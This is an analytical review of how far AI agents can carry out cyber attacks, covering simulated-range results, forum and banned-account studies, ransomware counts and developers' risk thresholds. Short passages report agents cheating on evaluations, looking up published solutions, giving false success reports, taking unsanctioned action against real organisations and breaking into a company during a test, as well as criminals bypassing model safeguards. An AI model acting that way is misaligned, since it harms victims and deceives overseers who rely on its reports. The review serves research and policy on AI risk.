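AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts with access to it. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
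| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The first figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement over earlier models is clearer, because none of them had completed the range.

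Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the early Mythos Preview completed 22. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that 16 steps are less than half the work because the later ones take longer and need more specialised knowledge. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the step where a model stalls doesn't show whether it lacks security knowledge or can't keep a long plan going.

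A model may also fail because it reaches its token limit. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker willing to spend more than AISI did might get further.

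A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. If a model at that price succeeded three times in ten, each complete attack would cost about $280 on average. Twenty hours of work by the Google expert in the DeepMind study, at $500,000 a year, would cost around $5,000. Twenty hours of work by a Conti employee on $2,000 a month would cost about $250, although few Conti employees could have done the whole job. So the model is much cheaper than a rare expert, but it would save little for a gang that already had capable people on low wages.

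Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. In July 2026 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A full attempt by DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost an estimated $1.19, though it didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

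AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the machinery. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

### Choosing between routes

The Last Ones contains a route its designers built in, whereas a real intruder has to choose between routes and recover when one fails. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test these skills. Irregular's staff study real incidents and draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes and what each step requires. From these trees they build new networks with dead ends, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but outsiders therefore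 can't check how realistic the scenarios are.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the company produced with OpenAI, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

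GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten long scenarios at least once. Its advantage is much larger there than on the single tasks, as expected when many steps must succeed in a row. If a scenario had 20 equally difficult steps, a model that got each one right about 94% of the time would succeed in 27% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to just over 97% would lift the overall rate to 59%, but a test of single tasks may barely detect the improvement per step.

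The evasion score barely changed. Evasion is the skill an APT depends on most, although a short task can't show how well an agent would hide for months. A model could also get better at everything except hiding and become more useful to extortionists than to spies.

Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

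### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security and no planned way to break in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network separated research from administration and ordinary office work, protected its internal traffic, and ran software that watches for attacks on individual computers. AISI gave the agent the goal of obtaining the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, and no other guidance.

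| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

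The agents formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is evidence that agents can do more than repeat documented attacks.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model succeeds reliably on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all twelve times only about one time in 20. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, since every run could have exploited the same oversight in this one.

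AISI misconfigured a router when setting up the range, which let the agents reach internal systems without having to break through to them first, as Mathur also reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The agents still had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. But it makes the test weak evidence of whether agents can get in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

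AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. AISI had also disabled some Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates, and no security team was watching.

Zero Energy was also harder than many real targets because it had no neglected old systems and no staff who might fall for a phishing e-mail. The NCSC thinks the network may be more secure than those of many companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, stressed that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security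 team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

### Networks that fight back

Like RAND's trial, AISI's The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. Most earlier tests also used passive targets, with known weaknesses that stayed open until the agent found them.

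Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the same networks with and without a second AI agent defending them. The defending agent could tighten security, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark network with 6 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defence |
| Benchmark network with 30 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defence |
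| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

These results show that an agent that succeeds on an undefended range can fail on a defended one, but not how well it could avoid detection. On the benchmark networks, the defending agent typically finished its first round of tightening security within the first 15 minutes of a one-hour session. If it closed the only way in, it could stop the attack without noticing an intruder. In the military exercise, existing security measures also helped sustain the defence when a smaller model was defending.

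Detecting the intruder didn't always stop the attack either. In the company exercise, the smaller model detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, or for the company that supplied the two exercises. They have an interest in showing that AI defenders work, so other groups should repeat the experiment. They argue more broadly that tests with defenders will stay difficult because better models help both sides. That is reasonable for a test, but many real victims won't have a defending agent. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's analysis of the GTG-1002 campaign, warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep pace.

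A noisy attacker can also succeed by being quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, while the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. A ransomware agent started on a Friday evening might finish before anyone read the alerts. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year gains much less from speed, so the lack of defenders in these tests matters more for judging APTs than for judging ransomware. None of the tests involved building or maintaining a botnet.

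Real networks are also larger and messier than ranges, though this doesn't always protect them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment in which ARTEMIS, a system of several agents, tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human testers. In 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

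### What the user still has to supply

The researchers in these tests did some of the attacker's work by choosing a target, connecting the agent to it and setting a goal that the agent could reach. A criminal has to find a victim who is vulnerable and able to pay. If he uses a commercial model, he also has to get round its safeguards and avoid losing his account. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would still have to get initial access with the model and "avoid or outpace" any security team.

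Money is a smaller obstacle, since an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget would cover both basic access to a network and a $168 run like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. But an unskilled buyer may still get access that doesn't work, or that leads to a company with nothing worth taking.

The attacker also has to know whether the agent has succeeded. In a test, a computer can check whether the agent produced the right flag or password. In a real attack, it is much harder to check whether the stolen files would frighten a company into paying, or whether the agent has reached all the backups. The operators of GTG-1002 had to check Claude's claims because some were false.

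Agents can also reach a goal in a way their users didn't intend. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions. The agents on Zero Energy couldn't look up solutions because AISI kept them off the internet. In a real attack, a criminal who asked an agent for proof that the backups were gone might get a convincing report even though the backups were still there. An experienced intruder would know what to inspect to find out whether they had been deleted.

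Better agents will probably take over more of this checking and setting up. One of the two conditions for the highest risk level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The user of such a model would still have to choose the goal and, in an extortion attack, collect the money.

None of these tests measured how much the user's skill still matters. To find out, researchers could give the same agent to novices and experts and let them choose among several defended networks, including some that cannot be breached. If the experts did much better, recordings of their sessions would show whether they had chosen easier targets, corrected the agent's mistakes, or known when to give up.

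## What forums, banned accounts and victim counts show

Tests show what an agent can do under good conditions. To find out what AI has changed in practice, other researchers read criminal forums, study accounts that AI companies have banned, and count the victims that ransomware gangs name. The forum research suggests that beginners have gained little from AI, while several researchers who study banned accounts or count victims think they have gained a lot.

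### A hundred million forum posts

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts made over more than 15 years on underground forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests, with little thought about how the code works). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

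The researchers could not read all of these, so they drew three samples. They took 300 threads at random and another 300 spread across topics that a statistical model identified. They used a language model running on their own computers to select 2,603 more that seemed to be about AI-written code. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

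The language model labelled 106 threads as ones in which someone said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that such detailed labels were almost always wrong. About 80% of the threads it picked did concern AI and coding, but they gave a misleading picture of the forums, because other uses of AI were far more common in the other two samples. The main use across the study was in get-rich-quick schemes, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money.

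### What beginners and skilled users got from AI

People who could already program found the models useful, mostly for ordinary software work, where a chatbot saved them from searching for error messages or looking up syntax. Beginners often didn't know what to ask for, and when the code failed they couldn't tell which part had broken. One user posted instructions for disguising malware with a model's help, and a more experienced member replied that a security analyst facing such work could go home after an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to find a new flaw or make malware harder to detect.

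Beginners also needed a model less than one might expect, because the forums are full of ready-made scripts. Their poor results with AI are compatible with *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which novices with AI-written code got further than novices with only the internet. The researchers in that trial supplied the code, whereas beginners on a forum have to get working code out of the model themselves.

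Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished software with AI but couldn't make money from it, and people who sold programming work reported falling prices.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. The language model selected at least 548 of the 575 threads the researchers analysed, or about 95%, compared with 81% in the first sample. The researchers had already found that the model's selection gave a misleading picture.

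Their argument about how people learn to hack depends less on dates. Newcomers to these forums want company, a reputation and a sense of belonging as much as they want information. One user complained about machine-written replies because he came to the forum to talk to people. Hughes and colleagues therefore think others have overstated chatbots' role as hacking instructors. They may be right about forum members, but people who prefer to learn alone are less likely to join a forum, and a chatbot would suit them best.

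### "Dark AI" products

Some sellers offer language models that supposedly have no safety limits and, in some cases, extra training on hacking material. Hughes and colleagues call these products "dark AI". The best known is WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 and got a lot of press coverage.

Forum users were very interested in these products but seldom described using them. They mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who had tried the products reported that they couldn't write usable code without expert guidance. The apparent developers of one product withdrew it and admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download. Hughes and colleagues also cite a study by Lin and others, who found only eight systems behind 212 services of this kind.

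Discussion of dark AI declined after early 2024, and users turned to bypassing the safeguards on mainstream models. By the end of that year many were frustrated, because a method usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards help even when some people get past them, since a criminal can't build a business on a tool that keeps failing. Users could avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own machines, but they found these slower and much less capable. That may be changing, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

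Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon has described a much more active market. She said that posts about AI on dark-web forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026). Several sellers now use the WormGPT name, and one Telegram channel for it has more than 15,000 members.

The figure of 38 can't include all discussion of AI, because Hughes and colleagues had already found tens of thousands of threads that mentioned it. Kaiser was probably counting something narrower, such as posts about hacking tools. Both sources suggest that talk about AI increased sharply in early 2026. The extended CrimeBB sample covers only seven more months than the first but contains about 77,000 more threads, although the collection may also have grown. But an advertisement for a tool isn't evidence that the tool works, and people may join a free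 channel only because they are curious.

### Two possible futures for cybercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios for how AI could change the criminal economy. In the first, the Stand-Alone Complex, someone packages agents into a "crime gang in a box" that lets one person run a business that used to need a whole staff. In the milder scenario, Vibercrime, criminals use coding assistants much as other programmers do. More beginners enter the market with fragile software they don't understand, but the business models stay the same.

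By July 2026 they had found elements of both, though in very ordinary forms, and the forums looked closer to Vibercrime. Nobody seemed to be selling a working gang in a box. But the ransomware affiliates who left their servers exposed to the internet had built something along those lines for themselves and had no reason to advertise it.

### What forum users don't post

Hughes and colleagues take the forums' silence about AI in hacking seriously because members normally sell or explain whatever works. The researchers saw members doing this with AI for romance scams and machine-written websites, exchanging methods and complaining about competition.

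That argument is weaker for the most profitable crimes. According to Help Net Security, the threat-intelligence firm ZeroFox found that public listings of access to hacked companies fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 a year later. Police had seized XSS and RAMP, two of the main forums where brokers sell this access, and a third, LeakBase, went down in March 2026. ZeroFox thinks the brokers very likely moved to private channels and sold as much as before. If so, the 40% fall in public listings does not reflect a fall in sales.

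A decline in discussion can also mean opposite things. Hughes and colleagues attributed the decline in posts about dark AI to disappointment with the products, but they concluded that posts about automatically written articles became rarer because users had found methods that worked and no longer needed to discuss them. They had read the threads, so both interpretations may be right, but they couldn't have distinguished the two cases by post counts alone.

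A forum study will tend to miss the beginners whom AI has helped most, because someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to post a question.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

AI companies can see requests that people are unlikely to post on a forum. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware and 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques, and 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

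These percentages describe only the banned accounts whose activities Anthropic knew enough about to classify, not attackers in general. Those accounts aren't a random sample even of the ones Anthropic banned, and they exclude attackers who used another company's model, ran an open-weight one, or went unnoticed.

The gap may be largest for skilled programmers. Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped them mostly with generic coding, and a company has little reason to ban someone for requesting generic code. Anthropic's sample therefore contains many people who made obviously malicious requests and probably few who, like the forums' more capable members, used the model mostly for generic coding.

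A request also doesn't show whether an attack worked. Some of the 560 may have received malware that a victim's security software would have blocked immediately. Others may already have had working malware and wanted it in a different programming language.

### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Murray and colleagues instead multiply the parts of their harm formula, so the result is zero if any part is zero.

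Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the three parts runs from 0 to 1. A man clearly intends harm (1) and gets working malware from the model (1), but has no known victim (0). Adding the parts gives him 2 out of 3, while multiplying them would give him 0. Guru and colleagues want to use the score to find people like him before they do any damage, which is sensible for deciding whom to investigate. But they acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an account with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

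Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, which is their most relevant finding for beginners. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). They conclude that attackers no longer need to be skilled to do high-risk things with AI.

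The way Anthropic chose the accounts could have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. Suppose that 60% of skilled attackers and 30% of unskilled ones are high-risk, but that investigators keep detailed records on only half of the unskilled, low-risk accounts because they seem unimportant. Out of 100 unskilled attackers, 30 high-risk and 35 low-risk ones would end up in the study. The high-risk share would then appear to be 46%, and the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers would shrink from 30 points to 14. Errors in judging attackers' skill from their requests would weaken the correlation further.

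Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, but the difference is partly a product of the scoring, because Anthropic gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

### From 33% to 56% in a year

The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model during live operations instead of only to prepare for them. If that observation is right, it is the study's best evidence that AI is reducing the need for expertise.

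They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could even explain all of it. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. The same rise would appear, with no change in the attackers, if Anthropic had become two and a half times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts and no better with the others.

A modest change in behaviour could also produce a large change in these percentages, because each account is classified only by whether it scores above or below a fixed threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about six points would be enough to produce the change. The techniques changed only slightly. Looking up user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools became 12% less common.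 The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

Google's reports from 2026 make it more likely that the change was real. Its analysts mostly described models helping attackers prepare at the start of the year, and agents working against live targets by May. Google has different customers and detection methods from Anthropic, so a mistake in Anthropic's scoring can't explain what Google saw. But the cases it described can't show how common the change was, and some involved skilled state-linked groups.

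### Counting victims on leak sites

Unlike forum posts and requests to a model, victim counts come after an attack, and they have been rising. Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware's Record Year* (2026) counted the organisations that gangs named on leak sites.

| Year | Victims named | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,081 | 22 |
| 2024 | 5,728 | 50 |
| 2025 | 7,458 | 73 |

In 2025, 124 groups named a total of 7,458 victims. Both figures are records, but Searchlight Cyber's data only go back to 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The number of victims hardly changed during the year, with 3,733 in the first half and 3,725 in the second, although criminals were starting to use AI agents in that period.

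The next big rise came in the summer of 2026. Check Point's count for July to September comes from Help Net Security, and its count for the previous quarter comes from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported the figures from Nord Security and the research firm Comparitech. For these two firms, the table's previous-quarter values are approximate, calculated from the growth rates they reported.

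| Firm | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Security | About 2,665 | 2,894 | 8.6% |
| Check Point | 2,139 | 2,830 | 32% |
| Comparitech | About 2,070 | 2,627 | 27% |

The three firms' counts are roughly similar for the summer but differ for the spring. Depending on the firm, ransomware grew either slightly or by almost a third. The totals for the first half of the year differ even more. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims, while ZeroFox's figures imply about 4,000.

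### Why a name on a leak site may not be a new victim

The organisations named had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks in Comparitech's count, or about 9%. Some of the others were real, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about an attack. But a new gang needs to look successful and can get publicity by listing companies it never broke into. Infobae reported that a new gang called Global Secret Group claimed 48 victims and posted more than half of them on the same day, and that not all the summer's claims were genuine.

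Victim counts can also be misleading when the victims are real. In July a group called DeadLock published a batch of cases that were apparently old. Another group, The Gentlemen, listed the clients of a company it had already extorted, so one break-in produced several names.

The count also depends on how many victims pay, because gangs use the sites to put pressure on those who haven't. If gangs break into 1,000 companies and list every one that refuses to pay, a fall in the share paying from 40% to 25% raises the number of names from 600 to 750 with no additional attacks. The share of victims who pay has fallen to the lowest level on record, so some of the growth in victim counts may reflect the gangs doing worse. Chainalysis found that their income fell by 35% in 2024, a year in which reported attacks increased.

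### Why a rise in attacks doesn't show that AI caused it

Check Point counted 117 ransomware brands in the summer of 2026, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. For the first time, brands outside the top ten made more than half of all victim claims, an average of about 13 each. If AI were letting beginners in, one would expect many small new gangs, and both Kaiser and ReliaQuest's Brandon Tirado give AI part of the credit.

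The growth in groups could also come from experienced criminals leaving large gangs to start their own. Searchlight Cyber lists six reasons for the growth, including rebranding, weak deterrence and its own improved tracking. It mentions AI only in the reason about easier entry, alongside experience and the availability of ransomware written by others. Nord Security explains the summer's numbers without AI. It thinks the market is recovering from police action against LockBit and other gangs, and that stealing data without encrypting it lets a gang attack more victims.

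Infosecurity Magazine reports that NCC Group links the 23% rise in claims in October to AI, which it thinks helps attackers find flaws faster. But NCC Group also warns that experienced people may be behind the new brands. If so, faster attacks by those people would explain the rise better than an influx of beginners.

Part of Kaiser's argument is that she sees far more attacks outside the United States, and she thinks AI is one reason. This is plausible because a language model lets a gang write to victims in languages that none of its members speak. But firms that count attacks disagree about whether the shift happened, which makes its cause hard to determine. ITPro's *The biggest change in ransomware is not simply that attacks are becoming* (2026) cites the data-security company Cohesity's finding that the American share of attacks fell from 51% to 34% over the summer, which seems to support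 Kaiser. Comparitech found that American attacks grew faster than attacks overall during the same months, so by its count the American share rose.

### What victims know about their attackers

The security firm Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them said that attackers had used AI. CBS News reported the survey in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026).

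The headline presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. In the same survey, 69% of victims had suffered more than one successful attack in a year. If each victim had suffered three attacks, and AI had played a part in a random 46% of attacks, 84% of victims would have experienced at least one attack involving AI. So the survey is compatible with AI playing no part in more than half of attacks.

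Victims also have little way of knowing whether an attacker used a language model. Someone who receives a fluent deceptive e-mail can't tell whether a model or a person wrote it. The specialists who investigated the attack on British schools had to infer from the timing of the commands that an agent was involved. Most companies have no such evidence, and a manager who has read about AI-powered ransomware may well assume that it hit his company, especially since blaming a new technology is more comfortable than admitting that an old password let the attackers in.

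Even if all the victims were right, the survey wouldn't show that AI had reduced the need for expertise, because it counts an experienced gang that used a model to translate a ransom note the same as a beginner who couldn't have attacked without AI.

Tomer Bar, who directs security research at Semperis, expects fewer mistakes in ransomware's encryption because criminals can test their code with language models. Researchers could check this, and get a better measure of AI's effect, by recording each year what share of new ransomware has flaws that let victims recover their files for free. A steady fall in that share, especially among new gangs, would be evidence that AI was replacing expertise in implementing encryption.

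### Do the sources contradict each other?

The forum posts, banned accounts and victim counts largely describe different people at different times. Hughes and colleagues read what members of open forums wrote up to July 2026. Guru and colleagues studied people whom Anthropic caught by March 2026. The victim counts cover any gang with a leak site, and their sharpest rise began in July 2026, when the forum data end.

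Anthropic recorded what people attempted, while forum users mostly described whether something had worked for them. Beginners might therefore be attempting more ambitious attacks with AI and still failing at most of them.

The findings would be consistent with each other even if a few beginners were succeeding. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 beginners try to become extortionists in a year, and that AI raises their chance of success from one in 400 to one in 200. The number who succeed would rise from 25 to 50, which would matter a great deal to their victims. But someone who read about 300 of these beginners on a forum would expect to find one or two successes with AI and about one without it, and would reasonably report that nearly everybody fails. The findings would also be consistent with AI having no effect on beginners.

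Guru and colleagues think that technical skill no longer distinguishes dangerous users of AI from the rest, whereas Hughes and colleagues think that people need skill to get anything useful out of it. The forum evidence is more direct on whether attacks work, because the risk score doesn't measure success. But much of that evidence concerns chatbots and the coding assistants of 2025, whose users had to notice mistakes themselves. In RAND's retest in April 2026, an agent solved every challenge from simple instructions, so the forum findings may already be out of date for beginners who use the newest agents.

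Anthropic could help settle this by following up some of the 832 accounts. It could choose low-skilled and high-skilled users who had asked for help with the same step, then work with victims or the police to find out which of them got into a network. This would provide the success rates that all three kinds of evidence lack.

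## How uplift findings are used to decide who gets access

Language model developers have to decide who may use their models without knowing how often attackers succeed with or without them. Several developers have published frameworks listing the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. Most of the evidence they use comes from tests of the model alone, and human trials like RAND's are at most a supplement.

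### What the cyber thresholds refer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

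Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. A model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might commit sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic addresses cyber attacks in a separate tiered framework, which it wrote to comply with a Californian law.

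| Threshold | What it refers to | Evidence used | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing a bottleneck | Automated tests with preset scores, expert testing, and the judgement of an internal advisory group | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Acting alone | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
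| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helping any attacker enough to cause severe harm | Early-warning tests and expert assessment | A written safety case, and an internal review before release |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | – | – |

None of these cyber thresholds is specific to novices, although OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons is. A model reaches that level if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The nearest equivalent for hacking is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework's second cyber tier refers to substantial uplift to "small organizations", and the examples include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones.

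### Harm that the thresholds miss

The frameworks are about disasters. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. SaferAI estimated that one kind of ransomware attack on small companies causes about $102 million in harm a year, which would have to be about 2,000 times larger to reach $200 billion.

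OpenAI uses a lower threshold for legal purposes, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But a thousand extortions that cost $800,000 each would count as separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A model could therefore turn many beginners into small-time extortionists without contributing to the kind of harm the frameworks are meant to prevent. The model might still reach OpenAI's High level, but only if the ability that helped them also met that level's definition.

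In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model undermines human control. Cyber attacks have no such level yet, though ordinary ransomware seems to fit the description well.

### What a test can rule out

The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that reviews developers' safety practices, found that they were mostly qualitative and that OpenAI had not clearly linked its levels to particular tests. A commentary on the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

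Developers argue in their defence that a precise threshold would soon be out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers belong to, points out that new flaws keep appearing, old ones get fixed, and today's advanced ability may become routine defensive practice. That's a fair reason to revise a threshold often, but a weaker reason not to say which results would meet it today.

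The tests are also better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. A model that can't solve simple security puzzles almost certainly can't attack a well-protected company by itself, but solving them all doesn't show that it can. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, so a High designation doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has confirmed the capability.

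### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the score of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High rating for cyber attacks. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, and called the rating a precaution in the model's system card.

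OpenAI still released the model to the public under this designation, but had to have safeguards against misuse in place first. It also started a pilot scheme to give defenders trusted access, and Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that the company offered credits for using its models to support security work.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its reasoning and can interrupt risky actions.

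These precautions applied inside the company because a model that can attack without human help may do damage before any customer has used it. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, although OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both the incident and Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

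OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

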